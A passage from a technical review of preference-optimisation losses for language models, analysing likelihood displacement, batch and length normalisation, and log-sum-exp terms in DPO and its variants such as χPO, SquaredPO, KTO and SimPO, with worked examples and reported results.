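| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "no"; also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; also "yes", "Yeah" |

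They found similar results with IPO, and with models that had skipped the fine-tuning step.

A token's logit is the inner product of a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, and the token's own vector. DPO adjusts the token vectors and also moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This move raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen answer. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can therefore make "Yes" more likely.

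For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement before training. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden vectors along the chosen response and H_r the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

H_c·H_r − |H_c|²

This has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as free parameters and sets a number of coefficients to one, so it needed a test. The test ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained some in the groups with the lowest scores. The edit distance between the two responses, which had earlier been suggested as a predictor, did not predict displacement. In high-scoring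 pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, as the gradient condition would suggest.

Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. The models were already fairly safe, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After training, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The loss improved, but much of the probability that refusals lost went to harmful answers.

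### Changing the link function

One group of remedies changes how the loss turns probabilities into scores. Let t be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO scores the response with β log t. A more general loss replaces the logarithm with another link function φ:

loss = −log σ( βφ(t_c) − βφ(t_r) )

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed φ(t) = t + log t and called the method χPO. The extra t comes from adding a second penalty, the χ² divergence, to the KL divergence. This term makes χPO sensitive to a joint shift in principle, but it has almost no effect on responses whose probabilities have already fallen. In the running example, t is 0.000045 for the chosen response and practically zero for the rejected one, so the loss is almost exactly DPO's.

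The extra term matters for responses that gain probability. A response must become 485 million times as likely to reach φ = 20 under DPO's link, but only about 17 times as likely under χPO's. This limits how much of the lost probability one response can absorb.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has four possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. The first answer has a reward of 0.5, one of the two rare answers has a reward of 1, and the others have 0. The dataset happens to contain neither rare answer, so it can't show which one is good, and training may end up favouring the wrong one. If it does, DPO at β = 0.1 gives that answer a probability of 0.94 and lowers the probability of both answers in the dataset, the first from 0.5 to 0.06. With the same mistaken reward, χPO raises the first answer's probability to 0.72 and gives the wrong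 one 0.26.

They also trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally well at their best settings. χPO degrades much less with a small β or a long training run, partly because it stays closer to the reference model at the same β.

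Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, went further with SquaredPO, whose link is φ(t) = (log t)/t, where t is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. They describe it as DPO with an adaptive β, because the score is the log-ratio multiplied by β/t. This effective β grows as a response loses probability, reaching about 22,000 times β at a log-ratio of −10. They argue that this strengthens regularisation and pulls the response's probability back towards its value under the reference model.

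When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs, 99.63% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in DPO's first epoch kept falling in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO the figure was 4.21%. The gap was smaller for a much smaller Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, with 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. These percentages cover only responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, so they don't show how many fell. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

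Judging by the formula, SquaredPO probably limits the fall in probability mainly by stopping early, which is a simpler explanation than a pull towards the reference. A chosen response whose probability has fallen gets a strong upward push while the pair is nearly tied. But once the rejected response is clearly lower, the very large effective β makes the scores so different that the push on both responses vanishes. At β = 0.01, with the chosen response at its reference level, SquaredPO has practically stopped pushing by the time the rejected log-ratio reaches −6, whereas DPO still pushes with 97% of its initial strength.

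The score peaks at a log-ratio of 1 and declines after that, so the loss pushes a chosen response back down if its log-ratio rises above 1. It also pushes a rejected response further up if its log-ratio is above 1, a failure worth looking for in the logs.

Pipano and colleagues' theory offers a general test for displacement, but the test is unreliable because it can give different results for the same loss. Each link is the derivative of a function f that defines the penalty for leaving the reference model, and they recommend an f whose minimum lies at t = 1 or above. DPO's usual f, t log t, has its minimum at t = 0.37. But adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves the minimum without changing the penalty or the loss, so DPO's loss also follows from t log t − t + 1, which has its minimum at t = 1.

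The win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-4, show what SquaredPO gained in practice.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO held up over four epochs, while DPO deteriorated badly. But SquaredPO's win rate of 51% means the model was hardly better than before training. Pipano and colleagues used settings that suit DPO and did not tune SquaredPO, so it may do better with tuning.

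### Weakening the push on the rejected response

The gradient condition suggests a more direct remedy, which is to shrink the rejected response's part of the gradient. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected log-ratio by a gate γ between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( β( chosen log-ratio − γ × rejected log-ratio ) )

The gate is a detached quantity, so training treats it as a constant at each step. The chosen response now falls only if γ g_c·g_r exceeds |g_c|². In their main version,

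γ = σ( 50(s − 0.1) )

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.02 at s = 0.02. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead, and its gate never falls below 0.44.

The gate depends on the rejected response's per-token probability, not on how far the response's probability has fallen. In the running example, the rejected response has a log-probability of −190. If it has 200 tokens, s is 0.39 and the gate is fully open, even though the response has become exp(40) times less likely.

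On Pythia-410M, gating reversed the fall in the log-probability of chosen responses. In the table, the first column of numbers shows the change in margin, and the other columns show changes in log-probability.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gated DPO, mean probability | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

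The IPO row is a useful control. IPO is shift invariant, yet its chosen responses fell by only 0.95, and it reached the same margin as the first gated version. Most of the improvement over DPO may therefore come from stopping at a smaller margin, with the gate adding about two units. A finite target doesn't fix the absolute level, but it limits how long training can keep pushing it down. Ren and Sutherland's remedy adds the rejected responses to supervised fine-tuning so that they start out less improbable. It did not help in this test, where chosen responses still fell by 12.2.

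The problem also varies widely between models. On the same data, DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it raised LLaMA-7B's by 1.13. With gating, the chosen log-probability rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The evidence that this improves the models is weak. Two GPT judges preferred the gated models' answers 52% to 69% of the time, but on only 30 prompts.

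*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models, where two answers about an image often share correct object names. Its coefficient on the rejected score stays at 1 until the margin reaches a target, then shrinks towards 0. The target grows with the combined length of the answers. In the paper's tests on InternVL3 models, this reversed the decline in chosen scores that DPO produced.

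The next table shows the results of the joint-shift check for these losses, with β = τ = 0.1. The check starts from log-ratios of −1 and −3 and lowers both by 2.

| Loss | At −1 and −3 | At −3 and −5 | Effect of a joint fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.598 | 0.598 | none |
| IPO | 9 | 9 | none |
| χPO | 0.584 | 0.596 | slightly worse |
| SquaredPO | 0.003 | about 10⁻³⁰ | better |
| Gated DPO, γ fixed at 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.826 | worse |

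A loss that prevents displacement should rise when both responses become less likely. Gated DPO's loss clearly rises while its gate is nearly closed, but χPO's rises only near the reference level. SquaredPO's loss falls, which is another reason to attribute its results to stopping training early. A more direct way to make the loss rise is to add a calibration term, which holds each response's own score to a target value.

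### When a falling probability does no harm

A fall in the chosen response's probability is sometimes correct. In the derivation of DPO, the best possible model gives each response a log-ratio of r/β − log Z(x). This is negative for any response whose reward is below β log Z(x), a kind of average reward weighted towards the best responses. If the chosen answer is the better of two poor ones, an ideal model should therefore make it less likely. At β = 0.1, the chosen log-ratio of −10 in the running example would be right for a response whose reward is 1 below that average.

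In the opposite case, both answers are good. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives an example in which the preferred answer has a reward of 0.95 out of 1 and the rejected answer 0.91. DPO trains the model to suppress the rejected answer, and after training the model's answers to that prompt became verbose and scored poorly. MaPPO reduces the damage by using the known rewards to reweight the rejected answer.

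A log-probability also applies to only one exact wording. When the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, most readers would not have noticed, because other spellings of "yes" replaced it. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. Pipano and colleagues' results after one epoch are consistent with this. The probability of chosen responses had fallen further under DPO than under SquaredPO, but DPO did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, with a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% against 29.2%.

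The chosen log-probability alone can't distinguish these cases, so the first check is to read what the model now writes. For refusal training, that means sampling answers to unsafe prompts and counting refusals. Tracking the probabilities of responses outside the pair also helps. If paraphrases of the chosen answer become more likely, the fall in the chosen answer's own probability is probably harmless. If the model's single most likely answer becomes more likely while paraphrases and unrelated good answers all become less likely, squeezing is the likelier explanation. A drop in quality as the fall deepens, as in DPO's later epochs on Reddit summaries, is weaker evidence, because the margin and the distance from the reference model grow at the same time.

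The best evidence comes from changing the amount of displacement and observing the behaviour. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores in their refusal experiment, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The filtering might have helped simply by removing so much data, but two other results point to pairs of similar responses as the cause. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, reproduced the drop. Training on more varied, human-labelled answers from other models raised the probabilities of the chosen responses and did not reduce refusals.

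## Normalising scores by batch, prompt and length

Many preference losses rescale or recentre their scores with a statistic of the batch, the prompt or the response's length. The model's log-probabilities can diverge while the loss looks stable, because the normalised scores often stay in a narrow range. The third check is therefore to find out which quantity the code normalises and whether gradient passes through the statistic it uses.

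### Normalising a quantity that training cannot change

In MMPO, the loss that Najafi and Fyshe propose, each response's score is its log-probability under the trained model plus a normalised term. That term comes entirely from the reference model. Its raw value is

v = β × (reference log-probability) + bonus

where the bonus is a setting for chosen responses and 0.1 for rejected ones. The code then finds the smallest and largest raw values among all responses in the batch and computes

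normalised v = (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the running example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −150. With β = 0.01 and a chosen-side bonus of 0.9, the raw values are −1.1 and −1.4. If the raw values in the batch run from −4 to −0.5, the normalised values are 2.9/3.5 = 0.83 and 2.6/3.5 = 0.74.

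Both normalised numbers stay between 0 and 1 however long training lasts, because the reference model is frozen. The trained model's log-probabilities can fall without limit, and the scores fall with them. Log-probabilities of −210 and −190 give scores of about −209.2 and −189.3, and log-probabilities of −2,100 and −1,900 would give scores close to those values. The normalisation only bounds a constant, so it can't help keep the scores from growing without limit, although Najafi and Fyshe credit it, together with a log-sum-exp term, with doing so.

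Normalising by batch removes most of β's influence. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 multiplies every reference term by 50, and the range of the batch grows by about the same factor, so the normalised values change little. This may well explain why MMPO's results vary so little with β, as Najafi and Fyshe suspect. They also trained a version without the normalisation, which lost some accuracy on general benchmarks and gained slightly in win rate. However, they trained it only at β = 0.05, so the experiment couldn't test this explanation.

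The stated purpose of the normalisation is to stop examples with extreme reference log-probabilities from dominating the gradient. But one extreme example pushes the normalised values of all the others closer together. If the batch also contained an unrelated rejected response with a reference log-probability of −2,010, the smallest raw value would be −20, and the two values in the example would become 0.97 and 0.95. The gap between them would shrink from 0.09 to 0.02.

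### Dividing the trained margin by a detached spread

The situation changes when a loss normalises the margin itself. Let s be the spread of the margins in the current batch, for example their standard deviation, and suppose the code detaches it, so that no gradient passes through s:

loss = −log σ(βm/s)

With s held constant, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin m has magnitude (β/s) σ(−βm/s). This is DPO's gradient magnitude with β/s in place of β, so the normalisation is equivalent to using a new β at every step.

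DPO's push fades because βm becomes large. Here the spread usually grows along with the margins, which keeps βm/s small and the push alive. In an idealised case, training multiplies all margins by the same factor, so s is always some constant c times m. The input to the sigmoid is then fixed at β/c, and

dm/dt = (β/c) σ(−β/c) / m

Multiplying both sides by m and integrating gives, for a margin that starts near zero,

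m = √( 2 (β/c) σ(−β/c) t )

The margin grows like √t, which eventually overtakes DPO's log t. With β = 0.1 and c = 1, the two compare as follows.

| Time | Margin under DPO | Margin with a detached spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 30 | 14 |
| 41,000 | 60 | 62 |
| 810,000 | 90 | 277 |

Bounding the input of a loss does not bound the scores that input is computed from. Here the input to the sigmoid stays at 0.1 and the loss at 0.644, so the loss curve would be flat while the margin grew without limit.

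Real runs will differ from this analysis. If the spread stops growing, the loss becomes ordinary DPO with a different β, and the margin again grows only as log t. AdamW also partly offsets the fading gradients in both losses, so the comparison strictly holds only for plain gradient descent. Subtracting a detached batch mean has a stronger effect than dividing by a spread. The margin of a pair at the batch average then grows linearly with time, because the sigmoid's input is always zero and the gradient on the margin stays at β/2.

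Kruzhilov proposes a correction for DPO that would also speed up the growth here. He divides the loss by β, which makes the push σ(−βm). β then controls only the margin at which the push fades, not the push's initial size, so comparisons between fixed values of β are cleaner. But dividing the normalised loss by its effective β, β/s, would leave a constant push of σ(−β/c), and the margin would again grow in proportion to time.

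Experiments in reinforcement learning support the general worry. Reinforcement learning methods of this kind weight each update by an advantage, the amount by which a response did better than expected. Many programs normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out that advantages should shrink towards zero as a model approaches its best, so that the updates become small. Dividing by a shrinking standard deviation prevents this and amplifies noise. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Without the normalisation, the model reached a similar training reward and did better on separate competition problems than with it. When they restored the normalisation in a run on about 40,000 problems, the advantages grew during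 training.

### Letting gradient pass through the spread

If the code doesn't detach the spread s, the loss no longer depends on the overall scale of the margins. Multiplying every margin m in the batch by 10 also multiplies s by 10, so every ratio m/s stays the same. Training can then lower the loss only by changing the margins relative to one another.

A batch of two pairs shows the difference. Suppose the loss is −log σ(m/s) summed over the pairs, where m is each pair's margin and s is the root mean square of the margins.

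| Margins | Push with s detached | Push with gradient through s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 0.087 and 0.046 | 0.065 and −0.022 |
| 20 and 60 | 0.0087 and 0.0046 | 0.0065 and −0.0022 |

With s detached, both margins rise, whereas with gradient flowing through s, the smaller margin rises and the larger one falls until they are equal. In the second case, the product of each margin and its gradient sums to zero over the batch, so with very small steps the loss leaves the overall scale of the margins unchanged. With real steps the scale grows slightly, because a step at right angles to the vector of margins always lengthens it. Other updates, such as those from another term in the loss, can change the scale freely.

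If s is the standard deviation instead of the root mean square, the loss can approach zero as the margins become equal and positive, however small they are. If the code also subtracts the batch mean, the normalised margins always average zero, so the loss does not reward ranking chosen responses above rejected ones on average.

A quick way to distinguish these arrangements is to multiply all trained margins in a batch by 10 and recompute both the statistic and the loss. If the loss is unchanged, the normalisation has removed the scale. In that case, searching the code around the statistic for "detach" or "no_grad" shows whether the margins will grow like √t or only drift.

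### Adapting β to the batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the best value of β depends on the data, so *β-DPO* changes it from batch to batch. With Pythia-1.4B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. A higher β helped when they replaced the rejected responses with a small model's output, which made them easier to tell apart from the preferred ones.

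Their rule uses M = β₀m, the margin in units of implicit reward:

β = β₀ ( 1 + α (batch average of M − M₀) )

M₀ is a running average of M over past batches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5, a batch average of 3 and a running average of 1, β is 0.2 for that batch. Since M₀ tracks the batch averages, β keeps returning towards β₀. Over a long run, the margins should therefore behave much as they do under DPO, where they have no finite target.

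Wu and colleagues say that a lower β allows more assertive updates on closely matched pairs. That is true of the optimum, but with plain gradient descent a lower β also makes the steps smaller.

β-DPO also selects pairs. It draws 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose M is close to the running average. This protects against outliers at both ends: pairs with a very large margin, which have little left to teach, and pairs with a very negative one, whose labels may be wrong. It also discards some correct labels that the model has not yet learned. The win rate on the dialogues rose from 26.2% to 30.2% for a 410-million-parameter model and from 51.5% to 57.1% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Selection contributed more in the small model, and the changing β contributed more in the large one.

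In the experiment most relevant to stability, Wu and colleagues compared using one β per batch with using one β per pair. They mixed easily distinguished, "high-gap" pairs into the original data and measured win rates.

| Share of high-gap pairs | DPO | β set per pair | β set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

Setting β per pair widened the distribution of margins, which they attribute to extreme values of β. The formula suggests that this happens because β becomes negative when a pair's M is more than 1/α below the running average, and a negative β pushes the margin further down. Averaging over a batch makes a negative β much less likely, and a lower limit on β rules it out.

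The units of M matter too. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, reran β-DPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It won only 8.7% of comparisons with plain DPO, and its answers were more than twice as long. But their version adjusts β using the margin m, whereas the original uses β₀m. At their β₀ of 0.05, this makes β 20 times as sensitive to changes in m. If the batch average of m falls 10 below its running average, the original rule with their α of 0.2 lowers β from 0.05 to 0.045, whereas theirs lowers it to their minimum of 0.001. Their result therefore illustrates the risk of using the formula with different units, and is little evidence about β-DPO as published.

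Every method of this kind makes the loss on a pair depend on the other pairs in its batch. Reshuffling the data changes β, and small batches make the statistic noisy. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses the distribution of margins to set a separate offset for each pair, and keeps a queue of recent margins to get a larger sample, though the queue includes margins from slightly older versions of the model. Khorasani and colleagues computed their statistics over the whole batch of 128 pairs, even though each processor handled one pair at a time.

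### Comparing each response with a batch average

KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses, needs no pairs. Each response has a label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss compares its log-ratio r with a reference point z₀. Leaving out the weights for the two labels, the loss is

desirable: 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) )

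undesirable: 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) )

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Estimating it properly would require new responses from the model at every step, so KTO approximates it. KTO pairs each prompt in the microbatch (the part of a batch that a processor handles at once) with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues block gradients through z₀ to make training more stable.

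If the model makes all responses more likely, mismatched ones included, the reference point z₀ rises with them and the loss doesn't improve. But z₀ can't go below zero, so it doesn't offset a general fall in likelihood in the same way. If the two responses in the running example, with log-ratios of −10 and −40, are labelled desirable and undesirable respectively, and z₀ is 0 and β is 0.1, the upward push on the desirable response is 0.0197 and the downward push on the undesirable one is 0.0018. DPO would push both equally hard. KTO therefore has some resistance to likelihood displacement, though Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that both log-ratios can still fall if the learning rate is too high.

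KTO has no finite target because its gradient with respect to a response's score never changes sign. The gradient shrinks as the score moves away from z₀ in either direction, so a desirable response with a very low score has almost no effect on training. This helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the example is merely difficult.

The reference point accounts for only part of KTO's results. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

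| Loss | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |

Estimating z₀ requires an extra pass through the model and at least two examples in each microbatch. Changing the microbatch size to fit a different graphics card also changes the loss, which does not happen with DPO. After supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest fixing z₀ at zero in that case.

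### Dividing by response length

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same change per token produces a larger log-ratio in a longer response. SimPO, which has no reference model, removes this effect by averaging over tokens. Its score for a response of |y| tokens is (β/|y|) × log-probability, and its loss is

loss = −log σ( chosen score − rejected score − γ )

where γ is a fixed offset. Suppose the chosen response in the running example has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200. Their log-probabilities of −210 and −190 become −0.70 and −0.95 per token. The raw sums rank the rejected response higher, and the averages rank the chosen one higher.

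Length is a fixed property of the data, so no gradient passes through it. Dividing by length gives each response its own coefficient, β/|y|. For responses of 200 tokens, SimPO's usual β of 2 corresponds to a DPO β of 0.01. The loss still pushes the difference in scores upward at every value, so length normalisation adds no finite target. Without a reference model, the score depends only on the average log-probability, which can't rise above zero, so the chosen response in the example can gain at most 0.70 per token. Any further growth in the difference has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

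*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for SimPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Starting model | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2 | 43.8 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, newer data | 51.9 | 55.6 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
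| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 65.0 |

SimPO is ahead in every row once the benchmark controls for length, but its raw win rate is clearly higher only for Mistral. Najafi and Fyshe found DPO better than SimPO in all their experiments. However, they tried β from 0.01 to 0.5, far below SimPO's usual range, and their formula for SimPO omits the division by length. They tested length normalisation separately in MMPO, where it raised accuracy on general benchmarks but not win rates.

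SimPO can be very sensitive to γ. When Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with β = 2 on closely matched pairs, the win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1 and 3.2% at γ = 6. To meet an offset of 6, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 3, so the rejected tokens must be on average about 20 times less likely.

Their own loss, ξ-DPO, replaces both settings with a ratio. If a_c and a_r are the average log-probabilities per token, it trains

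(a_c − a_r) / |a_c + a_r|

towards a target ξ and detaches the denominator. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. In the example it is 0.25/1.65 = 0.15, and it would be the same if the averages sank tenfold, to −7.0 and −9.5. The target therefore fixes how the two averages compare, but not how low they go. For ξ = 0.35, which Fan and colleagues used on one dataset, the rejected average must be about 2.1 times as negative as the chosen one.

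ξ-DPO scored 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO in length-controlled win rate on the four models, but only in a one-sided form that barely pulls back pairs beyond the target. With a full squared error, which does pull them back, the win rate on the newer Llama data fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the starting model. Fan and colleagues blame the pull on pairs that the model already ranks well. Here a true finite target did serious damage, while a loss that simply stops pushing worked well.

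Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) adjust for length more mildly in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They keep DPO's summed log-probabilities but discount the extra tokens of the longer response. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the last 100 log-probabilities of the chosen response are multiplied by α, which is between 0 and 1. Models trained this way wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter than those of models trained with DPO.

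Liu and colleagues' explanation for DPO's wordiness is less convincing. They show that the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's probability is larger when that probability is smaller, as it is for long responses. But a parameter change moves a small probability by a proportionally smaller amount, so the two effects cancel. Length more likely matters because a longer response contributes more tokens to the sum.

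### Learning a scale for each prompt

Judges agree more on some prompts than on others, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes equally noisy judgements everywhere. UNM-DPO, which Khorasani and colleagues introduced in September 2026, divides by a scale q that depends on the prompt. In its main version the loss is

loss = −log σ( (βm − τk) / q )

where k, from 1 to 3, is the strength of the preference that annotators reported, and τ converts it into an offset. A large q makes the loss less sensitive around the offset without moving the offset itself. An alternative version divides only βm by q, so that a large q also raises the margin needed to reach the offset.

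To learn q, Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. They use each pilot to compute margins for the group it did not train on. They then train a small network to predict from the prompt the q that would minimise the loss on these margins, keeping q between 0.5 and 2 with a geometric mean of 1. They freeze q before training the final model.

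Freezing keeps q from rising with the margins, so the √t growth doesn't occur. The effective β for each prompt stays between half and twice its set value. But the push is still positive at every margin, so UNM-DPO has no finite target either.

An earlier attempt to learn q and the model together shows why the limits matter. Most margins fell short of their offsets, and a larger q made the shortfall look smaller, so q rose almost to its upper bound for nearly every prompt, averaging 1.99. The resulting model was not clearly better than one with q fixed at 1.

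The next table gives win rates against DPO on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with a reward model as judge.

| Loss | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Offset only, q = 1 | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Offset and learned q | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Offset and length normalisation, q = 1 | – | 56.6% |
| Offset, length normalisation and learned q | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |

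In the 8B model, neither the learned scale nor length normalisation did much alone, but together they gained about ten points over the offset. Khorasani and colleagues offer a possible reason by proving, for a simplified case, that variation in response length can by itself produce different scales for equally noisy prompts, and that length normalisation removes this distortion. In a direct comparison, the full method beat the q = 1 version in 57.7% of cases (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs, and each result comes from a single run.

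It is doubtful that q measures noise in human judgement, because most prompts in the data have only one pair of responses, which is too little to separate noise from a small difference in quality. Khorasani and colleagues also tried predicting annotators' disagreement directly. The predictions correlated at only 0.015 with the actual disagreement, yet a model trained with the resulting scales beat DPO on a set of 400 prompts.

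The main drawback of UNM-DPO is the extra training its pilots require. For the 8B model, the pilots took about 1,130 updates, compared with 150 for the final model, so UNM-DPO used more than eight times as many updates as the DPO run it outperformed.

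## Reading the log-sum-exp terms in a loss

Najafi and Fyshe credit a log-sum-exp term with part of MMPO's stability, and many other preference losses contain one. Whether such a term stabilises training depends on its sign and on which responses' scores it includes. The fourth check is to find every log-sum-exp in the loss, note whether the loss adds or subtracts it, and list the responses it includes. In code, it may appear as logsumexp, log_softmax, cross_entropy, softplus or logsigmoid.

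### The gradient, and why subtracting the maximum changes nothing

For scores s₁ to sₙ, let

L = log( exp s₁ + … + exp sₙ )

The derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, and the derivative of the argument with respect to s_k is exp s_k. Multiplying the two gives each score's weight in the gradient:

w_k = exp s_k / ( exp s₁ + … + exp sₙ )

The largest score gets the largest of these softmax weights. The weights sum to one, so raising every score by 5 raises L by 5. L lies between the largest score and the largest score plus log n, which makes it a smooth version of the maximum.

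The standard protection against overflow, subtracting the largest score M, rewrites L as

L = M + log( exp(s₁ − M) + … + exp(sₙ − M) )

Subtracting M from every exponent multiplies each exponential by exp(−M). This lowers the logarithm by M, and adding M outside the logarithm restores the original value. In the softmax weights, the factor exp(−M) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Code that lets gradient pass through M computes the same gradient as code that detaches it, because the derivative with respect to M is +1 from the added M and −1 from the logarithm, and these cancel.

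The scores can therefore grow or sink exactly as they would without the shift. If anything, the shift makes runaway scores harder to notice, because it prevents a crash that would have revealed them.

### Three losses for one pair

Let a be the score of the chosen response and b the score of the rejected one. The table shows three losses at a = −1 and b = −4, the implicit rewards in the running example. The push on a score is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that score, so a positive push raises the score.

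| Loss | Push on chosen | Push on rejected | Lower limit of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(exp a + exp b) | +0.953 | +0.047 | set by the limit on probabilities |
| −a + log(exp a + exp b) | +0.047 | −0.047 | 0 |
| −a + log(exp b) | +1 | −1 | none |

Minimising a loss that subtracts the log-sum-exp of both scores pushes both scores up. If the scores are log-probabilities, their exponentials are the probabilities of two different responses and can't sum to more than one, so this term can't fall below zero. If the scores are implicit rewards, the term has a different but still finite lower limit. For example, at β = 0.1, a chosen response with a reference log-probability of −200 can't have an implicit reward above 20.

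This loss treats the two responses identically, so training on it alone can't teach the model a preference. It raises whichever response scores higher. With raw log-probabilities of −210 for the chosen response and −190 for the rejected one, nearly all of the gradient would go to raising the rejected response. Adding this loss to the DPO loss on the same scores cancels DPO's log-sum-exp term and leaves only −a.

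The DPO loss is the log-sum-exp of the chosen and rejected scores, minus the chosen score a. The sum contains exp a plus another positive term, so its logarithm always exceeds a and the loss stays above zero. The gradient with respect to a has magnitude one minus exp a's share of the sum. As the chosen score rises further above the rejected score, that share approaches one and the gradient approaches zero.

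Leaving the chosen score out of the sum removes both properties. With a single rejected response, log(exp b) is b, so the loss is b − a, or −βm. Its gradient with respect to the margin is −β at every margin, so the margin grows in proportion to training time.

| Time, β = 0.1 | Margin under DPO | Margin with only the rejected score in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 30 | 220 |
| 41,000 | 60 | 4,100 |
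| 810,000 | 90 | 81,000 |

A probability can't exceed one, so the chosen log-probability can't rise above zero. This doesn't stop the loss from falling, because the rejected log-probability can decrease without limit and the loss decreases with it.

The coefficient in front of the log-sum-exp also affects whether the loss has a lower limit. In −a + c log(exp a + exp b), lowering both scores by 1 changes the loss by 1 − c. If c is 1.1, the loss falls by 0.1 each time both scores fall by 1, so it has no lower limit, even though the chosen score is inside the sum.

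### More than two responses

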